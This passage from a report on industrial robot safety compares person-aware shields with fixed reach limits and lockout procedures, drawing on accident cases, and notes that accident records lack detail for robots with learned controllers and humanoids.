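Person-aware shields also add maintenance work, because their cameras and scanners need cleaning and calibration. If these sensors are inside the enclosure, someone has to go in to service them. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, an analysis of 303 accident reports, lists unexpected activation and sensor errors among its seven patterns.

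### Where a fixed limit could help

A fixed limit is most useful when the arm does not need to reach the place where the person gets hurt. According to RecallCheck's *Eldorado Artesian Springs, Inc*, the arm of a robotic bottle stacker in Colorado pinned a worker to a wall in June 2024 while the worker was clearing a jam. If barriers had kept the whole arm half a metre from the wall, it could still have hit the worker but probably could not have pinned them there. This assumes the arm could do its job without going closer.

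Fixed limits are less useful when robots pass parts to each other. Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a technician who was pinned between two parts and died while troubleshooting a welding line. One robot placed each part in a fixture in the next robot's cell, and a third robot removed the part after welding. A cylindrical limit around the first robot would have had to include that fixture, so it could not have protected somebody working there.

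To prevent accidents during maintenance, Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking it off so that nobody can restart the robot while someone is inside. According to RecallCheck's *Spears Caney Inc*, a six-axis arm broke six of a worker's ribs in February 2024 while the worker was adjusting it without this precaution. A shield is a poor substitute for cutting the power, but it could be useful for programming and fault-finding that need the arm powered. Sanderson and colleagues recommend running the arm at a slow, safe speed for such work.

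### Learned controllers and humanoids

The three US datasets end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before developers began putting VLA models on many robots. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* acknowledges that injuries from newer kinds of robot are poorly documented and that robot injuries lack standard classification codes.

None of the accident records described here contains enough detail to evaluate a shield on a learned controller. An investigator would need to know what the policy commanded, what the shield changed, where the sensors located the person and whether the shield's optimisation problem had a solution at that moment. For a humanoid, the record would also have to show whether the robot hit the person with a limb or fell on them. Accident reports seldom include even basic facts about the machine, and Suresh and colleagues propose adding the robot's model number.
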